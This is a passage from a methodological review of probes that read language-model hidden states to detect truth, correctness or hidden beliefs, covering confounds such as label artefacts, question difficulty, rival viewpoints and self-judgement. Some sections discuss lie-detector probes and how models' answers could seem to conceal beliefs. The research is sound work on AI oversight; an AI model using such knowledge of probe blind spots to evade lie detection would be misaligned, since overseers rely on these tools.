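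In other benchmarks, the prompt reveals the answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets in *PARALLAX* and report that four of the datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of the four, HaluEval, a score based only on the similarity of the two answers' wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 with no access to the model. A probe that reads how hidden states change between layers scored 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval questions, the same kind of probe scored only 0.62.

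The results were better on HaluBench, where models answered freely. This probe and a version of Azaria and Mitchell's both reached about 0.91 on Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across twelve models. The paper's results table lists 0.77 for the wording score, although its discussion describes that score as close to chance. The probes' lead of about 0.14 is evidence that they use information beyond wording similarity. But the wording score ignores length and completeness, so a trained text baseline like Villuri and colleagues' might narrow the gap.

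### Labels that share a cue with the probe

Researchers often label free-text answers automatically by comparing them with a reference answer. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If P is the share of the answer's words in that series and R is the share of the reference's words, the usual score is

2PR/(P + R)

Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". Then P is 1/6, R is 1 and the score is 0.29. *The Illusion of Progress* uses a threshold of 0.3, so this correct answer counts as wrong. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold, whether or not they were correct. When a language model judged the answers by meaning instead, the AUROC of one detection method on Mistral's answers fell from 0.852 to 0.584.

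Not all labelling errors make a probe look better. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what happens when the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their formula simplifies to

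measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

If A, a and b are all 0.8, the measured AUROC is 0.68. Random label errors therefore lower a good probe's measured AUROC but leave a useless probe's at 0.5.

Labelling errors are more dangerous when they depend on a cue the probe also reads. If a dataset has 500 long answers and 500 short ones, with half of each correct, length is unrelated to correctness. A keyword-matching rule might accept 100 wrong long answers, because longer texts contain more words that could match, and reject 100 correct short ones. Both a and b are still 0.8. But 350 long answers and 150 short ones are now labelled correct, so a probe that reads only length has an AUROC of 0.70. It would also pass a transfer test if the researchers labelled the new dataset with the same rule.

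Villuri and colleagues found this kind of artefact in their own experiment. With keyword labels, the ten text features had a higher AUROC in a transfer test (0.870) than the probe (0.856), whose score alone would suggest a robust internal signal. Stricter judging cut the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%, so most of the answers marked correct by keyword were wrong.

Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of labelling answers. They found that answer length was competitive with detection methods under labels based on word overlap, but came last under language-model labels, which agreed best with human judges. Length can remain a cue even with better labels, since the AUROC of 0.69 for length in *The Illusion of Progress* came from a language model's labels. There, length was associated with correctness and not just with labelling errors.

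### Plausibility without the premises

Even when answers are short and in a fixed format, a probe can detect some wrong ones because they sound wrong. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, the probes' AUROC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817 when the model saw the conclusion without its premises, and to 0.828 when it saw premises from a different argument. About 69% of the probes' advantage over chance therefore remained without the premises.

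The share depended on how the researchers had made the invalid conclusions. Negated sentences were easy to spot, with an AUROC of 0.933 from the conclusion alone. Role swaps, such as changing "the editor called the author" to "the author called the editor", were much harder. They keep the same words and sound just as plausible. The AUROC on role swaps was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. Plausibility can't explain a difference that large, so the hidden states must reflect some comparison between the conclusion and the premises, but there were only 46 role swaps.

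If a model accepts an invalid conclusion and the probe rejects it, the probe may have detected that the sentence is odd, not that it doesn't follow from the premises. The probe's reading and the model's answer would then concern different questions. To test for a related problem, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* made false answers more probable than true ones, using prompts with worked examples that gave false answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them. Many earlier probes tracked how probable a response was, or whether it complied with an instruction. All eight probes failed at least one of three tests in which truth conflicted with another property.

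A probe and a model's answer can also agree and both be wrong if they rely on the same misleading cue. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that when models learn misleading associations in training, the resulting false answers are often confident and hard for probes to detect.

### Making the answer uninformative

Bhandari and colleagues designed training labels that no feature of the question and answer can predict by itself. They proceeded as follows:

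1. They sampled 32 answers to each question in TriviaQA and marked each answer correct or wrong by comparing it with the reference.
2. They added the word "True" or "False" after the answer.
3. They trained the probe to predict whether the added word was appropriate, reading the hidden state at that word.
4. They balanced the training data so that the four possible combinations were equally common.

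| Answer | Added word | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | 1 |
| Correct | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

Correct answers have a target of 1 half the time, and so do wrong answers. Knowing that an answer is long, fluent or complete therefore doesn't help predict the target, and neither does knowing the added word. To beat chance, a probe has to combine information about the answer with the added word.

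The researchers trained small neural networks this way on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and tested them on two new question sets. One was HaluEval, without the supplied passages and with answers the models wrote themselves. The other was PopQA. They also trained ordinary probes to predict correctness directly from the last token of the answer. The table gives the AUROCs:

| Model | Test data | Four-class labels | Ordinary labels |
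|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The four-class probes did better in five of the six transfer tests. For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probes were better on TriviaQA but worse on the new data, as one would expect if they had learned cues specific to TriviaQA. The labels on PopQA are also less reliable. About 22% of Llama's responses there asked for clarification, such as which of several people with the same name the question was about, and the matching rule marked these responses as wrong.

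The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two kinds of probe read different tokens. Adding "True" or "False" may itself prompt the model to assess the answer, which would make the hidden state more informative about correctness whatever labels were used. Training an ordinary probe at the added word would settle this, but the researchers left that for future work. When they applied the four-class networks to the last token of the answer, the AUROC was 0.70 for Gemma but not significantly above chance for Llama or Qwen. In those two models, the probes may be reading an assessment made only after the model processes the added word, rather than doubt that was present while it answered.

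The scheme still lets a probe rely on surface cues, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each of the 1,000 answers from the length example appears twice, once followed by "True" and once by "False". A probe could predict 1 for long answers followed by "True" and short ones followed by "False", and 0 for the rest. It would be right 80% of the time using only the answer's length and the added word. Neural networks can learn such combinations, and here they outperformed linear probes by 0.05 to 0.10 on TriviaQA.

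A linear probe can't exploit the loophole just by adding separate signals for length and for the added word. It can do so only if the model has already combined the answer with the word in its hidden state. The best linear probes still had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71 on TriviaQA and 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval, so they are the better evidence for an internal correctness signal. Such a signal probably exists and carries over somewhat to new questions, but it is too weak to be used to interpret a single disagreement, since even the best neural network was only 69% accurate on TriviaQA.

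## Differences in difficulty between items

A probe with 90% accuracy and a model with 85% would disagree on 22% of questions if every question were equally hard. Real test sets mix easy questions with hard ones, so most disagreements fall on the hard ones. A probe can also learn to recognise hard questions and so predict the model's mistakes without detecting whether any answer is true.

### Disagreements gather on hard questions

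Suppose half the questions are easy, and the probe and the model's stated answers are each right on 99% of them. On the hard half, the probe is right 81% of the time and the answers are right 71% of the time. The overall accuracies are still 90% and 85%. If the errors are independent within each half, the disagreement rates are

easy: 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 2%

hard: 0.81 × 0.29 + 0.19 × 0.71 ≈ 37%

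About 95% of disagreements are therefore on hard questions. If those questions share a subject, a researcher who reads the disagreements might conclude that the model hides its beliefs about that subject.

Comparisons between topics can mislead in the same way. If 80% of geography questions and 20% of medical questions are easy, the probe and the model will disagree on 9% of the geography questions and 30% of the medical ones, even though the disagreement rates for easy and hard questions are the same in both topics. More questions are easy for a stronger model, so it will tend to disagree with its probe less often, but that doesn't show that it is more honest.

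A fair comparison needs questions that are about equally hard for the model. One way to measure difficulty is to have the model answer each question several times and count how often it is right. The count should exclude the answer being compared with the probe, because including it would select questions partly by the error being studied.

Differences in difficulty also make a model's mistakes easier to predict. In the example, a score that is high for every easy question and low for every hard one predicts whether the model's answer is right with an AUROC of 0.77. Within either half, the score doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all.

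### "Will I be right?" and "Is this true?"

Researchers train many probes to predict whether a model's answer will be correct, not whether a particular statement is true. These targets differ when the statement is false and the model rejects it, because the model's answer is then correct.

Probes for correctness often read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. Suppose such a probe outputs 0.3 for a question about where an obscure river rises. The output is 0.3 whether the model then answers "Peru" or "Brazil", so it can't be a judgement that either answer is false. A researcher who sees it next to a confident "Peru" might still mistake it for one.

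Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested the two targets separately. Two models wrote programs and then gave a one-word verdict on whether each was correct. One kind of probe predicted whether the program passed its tests, and another predicted whether the model's verdict was right. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the researchers trained both kinds on algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical programming tasks. The program probe had an AUROC of 0.656, while the verdict probe had 0.480, slightly below chance.

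Goel and colleagues found the same separation in their arithmetic experiment. Their probes detected planted errors but could not predict which ones would lead to a wrong final answer. The researchers counted a failure only if the model solved the same problem without the planted error, so a probe could not score well merely by detecting hard problems.

### Predicting success from the question alone

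To find out how much a probe owes to the question, researchers can try to predict a model's success without using the model's hidden states. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, turned each question into a list of numbers with sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. They then trained a classifier on those numbers to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. They call the classifier's score the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE, and estimate the contribution of the model's own states as

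model-side effect ≈ score of the probe on the model's states − AQE

The reasoning is that sBERT is too small to know many facts and contains no information about LLaMA, so the classifier has to rely on properties of the question. Seo and colleagues describe three such properties:

- A model may be good at science and poor at history, so the topic predicts its success.
- A guess is right half the time on a question with two options, but almost never on an open question.
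- Some datasets list only one of several correct answers. For instance, one gives only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers count as wrong. Such gaps are more common in some topics than in others.

The AQE, the AUROC of a classifier given only the question, ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. It was highest on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, at 0.826. A probe on LLaMA's hidden states reached 0.888 there, so the hidden states added only 0.06. When the training and test questions came from different topics, the AQE fell to 0.576 and the probe's AUROC to 0.703. Much of the probe's original success had therefore depended on the topic, but its lead over the question-only classifier grew to 0.13, which is some evidence that it also picked up information about the model itself.

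The subtraction gives only a rough estimate, because AUROCs are not additive and sBERT may miss features of a question that a larger model represents. If it does, the remainder overstates how much information the hidden states contain about the model in particular.

Simple measures of difficulty can be enough to predict whether a model will answer correctly. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions to logical arguments and tried to predict correctness from four features, including the number of premises, the depth of the argument and the length of the prompt. In transfer tests, these features predicted correctness better than every probe that read the hidden states before the answer.

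Other experiments favour the hidden states. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the final token of trivia questions in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and compared them with classifiers trained on question embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. The best classifier did slightly better than the probes on held-out trivia questions. But the probes scored 0.05 to 0.18 AUROC higher on questions about which country a city is in, and 0.10 to 0.22 higher on the birth years of notable people. Neither method worked well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

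The benefit of using hidden states also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that hidden states added little to prompt features in Qwen3-1.7B on the paper's own questions. It found a much larger benefit in Llama 3.2 3B, whose probe was 21 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the best prompt-based classifier on PopQA and TriviaQA. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained only about 6 points on PopQA.

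These leads show that hidden states can contain information that simple descriptions of a question leave out. That information may not be about the model itself, because another capable model might represent the difficulty of the same questions just as well.

### Probing a different model

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three factual datasets and two mathematical ones. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether its answers would be correct, using hidden states from the end of the question. Some probes used the model's own hidden states, while others used those of a different model given the same question.

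On the full test sets, a model's own states predicted its success only about as well as another model's states did. Gemma's own states had a small advantage on factual questions, but they were also usually the best at predicting the other models' success, so their advantage may reflect a better representation of questions in general. *Generalized Correctness Models* similarly found that a predictor trained on answers from many models predicted other models' success no worse than its own.

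Ashuach and colleagues attribute the result to how often the models succeed and fail together. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe that perfectly predicted Gemma's success on factual questions would therefore predict Llama's with about 80% accuracy, without any information about Llama.

To remove this overlap, they tested the same probes, without retraining, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table shows the AUROC of the probe on a model's own states minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's states, averaged over layers. The figures are from a version of the experiment that added Qwen3-32B.

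| Target model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, models differ | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, models differ | MATH, models differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |

In the main experiment, a model's own states had a significant advantage in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, but none in mathematics. The advantage was near zero in early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it came from the model retrieving a fact or failing to.

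Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%, but this is not 5 points of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own states close:

(own − other) / (1 − other)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, using its own states instead of the other model's raised AUROC by 0.034, which closes 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score. This implies an AUROC of about 0.50 with the other model's states and 0.53 with Gemma's own, so even the better probe was close to chance on these questions. The advantage was larger at the best layer, ranging from 0.03 to 0.08 on TriviaQA for the three models in the table.

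On the full test sets, question difficulty is a confound. If another model's hidden states predict a model's mistakes as well as the model's own do, accurate prediction is not evidence that the model recognises its own mistakes. The restricted test supports some model-specific knowledge, because general difficulty can't explain why one model succeeded and the other failed on the same question.

The amount of that knowledge is uncertain, partly because selecting questions where exactly one model is right makes the other model's probe less accurate. When Gemma's states indicate that Gemma will succeed, Llama is usually more likely to succeed too, but on the selected questions Llama fails whenever Gemma succeeds. This effect may account for some of the measured gap. It could arise only if Gemma's states carried information about Gemma's own success, so it is still evidence of model-specific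 knowledge.

Much of the overall signal seems to reflect familiarity with the subject. Probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance when the model's input was only the names and nouns from a factual question. Hidden states may therefore indicate that the model has little information about a person, which is a reason to expect a wrong answer. They can do so without containing the right answer or any judgement that the model's answer is false.

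### Comparing attempts at the same question

Another way to control for difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer from the same model to the same question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how an ordinary AUROC mixes this comparison with an easier one:

pooled AUROC = λ × within + (1 − λ) × between

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. "Within" is the AUROC on those pairs, and "between" is the AUROC on pairs from different questions. A score that depends only on the question is the same for every attempt at that question, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. If a dataset has only one attempt per question, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC includes no within-question comparisons.

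Even with several attempts per question, λ is usually small. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured how well the certainty of a model's output predicts whether its reasoning leads to a correct answer. One measure, the logit gap, had an AUROC of 0.801 across questions but only 0.583 within them. The pooled AUROC was 0.799 because about 99% of pairs came from different questions. A model's output confidence can therefore reflect question difficulty, just as a probe can.

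Bulut first tested how well difficulty alone predicts correctness, using 192,315 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote to mathematics problems. The success rate of the model's other attempts at a problem predicted, with an AUROC of 0.873, whether a given attempt was right. This method uses neither the text of the attempt nor any hidden state, yet it scores as well as many published probes.

Bulut then trained a probe on the first four tokens of solutions by a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, about chance, on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare. A probe designed to find differences within problems reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three problems, and in two of those the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones.

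The programming probes show a weaker version of this pattern. Campos and colleagues trained predictors of program correctness on one programming language and tested them on another. The AUROCs were 0.67 to 0.81 when pooled across problems, but 0.58 to 0.64 among programs written for the same problem. The predictors were therefore better at finding problems the model tends to fail than at choosing between its solutions to a given problem.

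*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) provides the best evidence for a signal within questions. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs the same layers four times on each token, and read its hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning about logic questions. The test used only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion.

Across questions, a probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.683, and a combination of question features and the model's token probabilities had 0.681. But Kirin also compared 73 pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of these pairs, while the combination of question features and token probabilities did so in 52%.

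The visible text can explain that result, though difficulty can't. A simple classifier given the words of the question and the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs. The probe's success also came mainly from pairs in which the conclusion would appear sooner in the wrong answer, so the probe may have detected that a conclusion was coming early. On GSM8K, the probe picked the right answer in 53% of pairs, which was not clearly better than chance.

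## Properties and viewpoints mistaken for the model's belief

A probe can beat every baseline for length, wording and difficulty and still measure something other than truth. Properties such as "most people believe this" or "a textbook would include this" coincide with truth on nearly all the statements researchers use to train probes. A probe that has learned one of these properties may contradict a model's answer when a statement has the property but is false, or lacks it but is true.

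Suppose common opinion is right about 980 of the 1,000 statements in a training set. A probe that tracks common opinion perfectly is 98% accurate. One that tracks truth with some noise might be 95% accurate, so researchers who choose by accuracy would keep the wrong probe. That probe would classify "Humans have exactly five senses", which many people accept, as true. A model that correctly answers "false" would then seem to be denying something it believes.

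### Why labelled data can't exclude every rival

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this problem is worse for truth than for most things a classifier might learn. Training statements have to be ones that the model could know about and that people can label without ambiguity. The second requirement excludes claims such as "We are morally responsible for our choices". The paper lists eleven properties that nearly coincide with truth on the remaining statements, including "true and socially acceptable to assert", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by person X".

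They compare this to an image classifier that sees cows only on grass and camels only on sand. It may learn to recognise the ground and call a cow on sand a camel. Photographs of cows on sand would fix that. To do the same for truth, researchers need statements on which truth and the rival property differ, and they have to know which of those statements are true. Some rivals meet that condition and others can't:

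| Rival property | Statements that would exclude it | Can researchers label them? |
|---|---|---|
| True and written like an encyclopedia | True statements in casual language | Yes |
| Commonly believed | Misconceptions and surprising facts | Yes |
| Believed by a particular person | That person's known mistakes | Yes, but not for every possible person |
| Accepted by scientists today | Truths that scientists reject today | No |
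| True and verifiable | Truths that nobody can verify | No |

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* gives a good example of data designed to separate truth from belief. For each of 15 historical characters, the researchers wrote false statements that people of the time accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on the same topics that they would have rejected. Since all the statements are false, a probe that responds only to truth should give both groups similar readings when the model is not playing a character.

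Training a probe not to track one property mistaken for belief may leave it tracking a similar one. Lampinen and colleagues first trained a probe on questions with no preceding conversation. When a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of each real answer, the probe's ranking reversed. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned which answer was appropriate in the context, so they added opposite-day conversations to the training data. The new probe handled those conversations, but it later ranked wrong answers about chakras above right ones.

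How much it matters that a rival property hasn't been ruled out depends on how the probe is used. A probe that reads scientific consensus is about as good as one that reads truth for flagging errors in encyclopedia articles. A probe for "true and verifiable" would be much worse on open questions, because it would give low readings to every unsettled claim regardless of the model's view. For a plain falsehood like "Paris is in Germany", nearly all the rivals on Levinstein and Herrmann's list would produce the same reading as truth. Most of them therefore can't explain a disagreement about such a statement, though the probe could still be reading the opinion of someone in the prompt.

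### Coherence doesn't single out truth

Burns and colleagues based their label-free method on the claim that few features other than truth are likely to be consistent across a statement and its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann reply with a short proof. For any proposition A, Pr(A) + Pr(not-A) = 1. If A is "x is true and has property P", then its negation is "x is false or lacks P", so

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1

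P can be any property. Suppose P is common belief, and the probabilities are 0.70 that x is true and commonly believed, 0.10 that it is true but not commonly believed, 0.15 that it is false but commonly believed, and 0.05 that it is neither. The two terms are then 0.70, the probability that x is both true and commonly believed, and 0.30, the probability that it is not both. For truth alone they would be 0.80 and 0.20. Both pairs add up to 1, so a researcher can't use the sum to determine whether the probe has found truth or the combination of truth and common belief.

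The proof is weaker against some rivals than it looks. To pass, the probe has to give the negated sentence a reading of 0.30, the probability that x is false or not commonly believed. A probe that measured "true and commonly believed" for both sentences would give the negated sentence at most 0.05, assuming people don't commonly believe both x and not-x. Its two readings would then sum to at most 0.75 instead of 1, which training would penalise.

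"Commonly believed" on its own does better, because where opinion is settled, people believe exactly one of x and not-x. The viewpoint of a perfectly consistent person does best. That person's degrees of belief obey every law of probability, so no coherence test could distinguish them from the model's own. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that testing all the laws would exclude some properties, but they don't think it would come close to isolating truth.

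*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that a probe can get zero loss under Contrast-Consistent Search by tracking any yes/no property of a question. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not, and let the probe's two readings be p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The readings add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both parts of the loss are zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe or that a linear probe could produce these readings.

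### Probes that found a character's opinion

The same 2023 paper therefore tested what unsupervised probes find in practice, using Chinchilla-70B and two versions of T5-11B, all now old. In one experiment, the researchers added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, after film reviews. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. In the version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically.

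In another experiment, the prompt left out Alice's opinion of the text in question but described her as someone who always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes, which differed only in their starting weights, matched her wrong answer on those texts. Other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate.

These results don't prove that the probes read a representation of Alice's beliefs. The paper points out that in the first experiment a probe could detect whether the "positive" or "negative" after Alice's name matched the word at the end of the prompt. Unsupervised probes also detected whether a prompt ended in "Banana" or "Shed", which has nothing to do with anyone's opinion. The safest conclusion is that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

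Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, as expected, since an opinion inserted at random can't predict the labels. They could still fail if a viewpoint agrees with the truth throughout training but departs from it later. The paper predicts that capable models will represent many viewpoints, including those of political groups and famous people, because doing so helps predict what people write. If so, researchers can't realistically list every viewpoint and pick out the model's own.

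### True in the world, the passage or the story

A passage of text can supply a viewpoint without mentioning anyone's opinion. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) told models that they were looking at a picture, described it with a sentence such as "Four children are playing in some water," and then added a claim such as "The children are wet." The models had no picture, so the claim could be true only relative to the description.

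In Llama-2-7B, one probe trained on such pairs gave an average reading of 0.90 to claims that followed from the description and 0.10 to claims that contradicted it. Without any description, the average was 0.51. The probe was right to depend on the relevant description, but it also responded to context that should not have mattered. An unrelated description shifted readings about 72% as far as the relevant one, and a string of random characters shifted them 57% as far. Labeling the relevant description incorrect in the prompt moved the averages only to 0.81 and 0.19. A model that took this label into account could therefore give answers that contradict the probe without hiding anything.

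Schouten and colleagues also distinguish two reasonable ways for a model to treat an earlier statement. It can accept the statement because the text asserts it, or it can rely on its own assessment of whether the statement is true. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version leaned further towards accepting assertions than the base version. If a probe reads the model's own assessment and the answer takes the statement as given, the two will differ because only the probe reflects whether the model judges the statement true.

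*About the Unreal* (2025) explains that someone who says "Superman is strong" means that he is strong in the comics. That claim is true, even though the real world contains no strong man called Superman. A probe reading of "false" for the claim that such a man really exists is therefore compatible with the model answering "true" to the claim about the comics.

A probe's output also depends on how researchers label fiction. Ying and colleagues treat "Peter Pan can fly" as a true statement of a fictional kind. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) classes statements about fictional places, medicines and words as neither true nor false, including claims that a medicine treats a disease when the fictional source supports them. A probe trained on the first set of labels should accept "Peter Pan can fly" and one trained on the second should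 not, but neither result would reveal what a model believes about Peter Pan.

Role-play can change the viewpoint within a single conversation. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a scripted argument in which two copies of a model took opposite sides on whether they were conscious. The probe's readings shifted back and forth depending on which side was speaking. But after a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, readings for related questions hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the shifts reflect the role being played, not a change in what the model knows.

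During the conversation about chakras, the model's accuracy on chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%, so its answers reversed along with the probe's readings. The new answers seem to conflict mainly with readings taken before the conversation.

The "default belief" in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* avoids some of this ambiguity because it is always the ordinary assistant's belief. But the study discards questions that the assistant gets wrong, so the assistant's view matches the truth on every remaining question. Researchers need cases where the assistant's view is mistaken to tell which of the two a probe follows.

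### Correct answers and endorsed answers

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected such cases from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The questions were mathematics problems and requests to name the actor who played a given film character. Lu sampled eight answers to each question, kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and picked one of each at random. The same model then had to say Yes or No to whether it believed each answer was correct. This self-judgement, combined with whether the answer really was correct, gives four groups:

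| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

Lu read the hidden state at the last token of the answer, before the model saw the request for a judgement. Writing μ for a group's average hidden state, the study compares three directions:

W_mixed = μ_A − μ_D

W_judgement = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]/2

W_correctness = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]/2

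The first compares correct answers that the model endorsed with wrong answers that it rejected, so correctness and self-judgement change together. It equals the sum of the other two. W_judgement takes differences between equally correct answers that the model judged differently, while W_correctness takes differences between answers that the model judged the same way but that differ in correctness.

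Comparing a probe's scores on correct answers the model rejects with its scores on wrong answers the model endorses shows whether the probe tracks correctness or the model's own judgement. The correct but rejected answers should score higher if it tracks correctness, and the wrong but endorsed ones should score higher if it tracks the model's judgement.

#### How correctness labels can produce a self-judgement probe

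Researchers don't normally have self-judgement labels, so they subtract the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. A toy example shows why this can go wrong. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the second is 2 for an endorsed answer and −2 for a rejected one. Group B, the correct answers the model rejects, is then at (1, −2), and group C, the wrong answers it endorses, is at (−1, 2).

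In Lu's film data, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 84% of the correct answers and 41% of the wrong ones. At those rates, the second number averages 1.37 for correct answers and −0.38 for wrong ones, so the difference between the averages is (2, 1.75). This direction gives B a score of 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 and C a score of 1.5. The wrong answers in C therefore score higher than the correct answers in B, even though the researcher used only correctness labels to find the direction.

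Lu found this pattern in all eight tests in which a direction fitted on correctness alone moved to the other kind of question. The table gives the AUROC for ranking C above B, so values above 0.5 mean that the direction followed self-judgement:

| Model | Fitted on maths, tested on films | Fitted on films, tested on maths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.722 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.567 |
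| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.721 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.874 | 0.686 |

Every confidence interval was above 0.5. Question difficulty can't easily explain the results, because each question contributed one right and one wrong answer to the data used for fitting.

Even W_correctness, which should cancel the effect of self-judgement, didn't work as intended. In the toy example it would rank every B answer above every C answer, but in Lu's cross-domain tests its AUROC for that ranking was 0.167 to 0.441, below the chance level of 0.5. Across all four groups, its scores rose with both correctness and endorsement, but more with endorsement, so it carried some information about correctness that comparing only B with C doesn't show. W_judgement tended to rank endorsed answers above rejected ones in all eight tests, with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928.

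The difference between the two directions remained after Lu adjusted for the length and probability of the answers. But the study tested only directions based on average hidden states. A nonlinear or task-specific probe might detect correctness better.

#### What this means for a disagreement

A probe that follows self-judgement can give a high reading to a mistake the model endorses. This makes it a poor measure of truth but possibly a better measure of the model's own view, which matters more for a claim of hidden belief.

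Disagreement between such a probe and the model's answer still need not involve anything hidden. The model wrote the answers in group B and then rejected them when asked. Sampling can produce an answer that the model would reject on reflection, and a low probe reading may predict that rejection. In that case, anyone can find the model's doubt by asking a follow-up question.

A Yes or No answer is also an imperfect record of a model's view. Llama-3.1-8B rejected 78% of the film answers although half of them were correct, while Qwen2.5-7B accepted 84% of its mathematics answers. Some of these judgements may reflect a general preference for one word, like the threshold offsets found in other yes/no tasks. In further tests on exam questions and TruthfulQA, Lu replaced Yes and No with X and Y and swapped their meanings. W_judgement still did better than W_correctness in all 16 comparisons, although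 four were inconclusive. Lu adds that a judgement could reflect familiarity, fluency or commitment to an answer rather than whether the model assesses it as correct.

Lu also selected the cases narrowly, keeping a question only if the model gave Yes a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for each of the two answers. For OLMo-3-7B, 5,549 mathematics questions yielded 362 usable pairs. The results show what the directions track when correctness and a confident self-judgement conflict, but not how often they conflict in ordinary use.

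### Confidence that tracks consistency

A related experiment trained models to predict their own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, added a linear probe and a small set of trainable weights to ten open models. Before answering a multiple-choice question, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the correct option. The researchers compared this trained confidence with the model's actual accuracy and with its output consistency, defined as

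consistency = 1 − H/log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

Training raised the average correlation between confidence and accuracy on held-out topics to 0.73, compared with 0.04 when untrained models stated their confidence in words. But on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was high for many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned to recognise its mistakes.

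The result was reversed for arithmetic, where confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The held-out arithmetic questions closely resembled the training questions, so the model could have learned how well it does on each type. Models trained on arithmetic again tracked consistency when the researchers tested them on science and medicine. Across all the datasets, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as questions became less similar to the training data.
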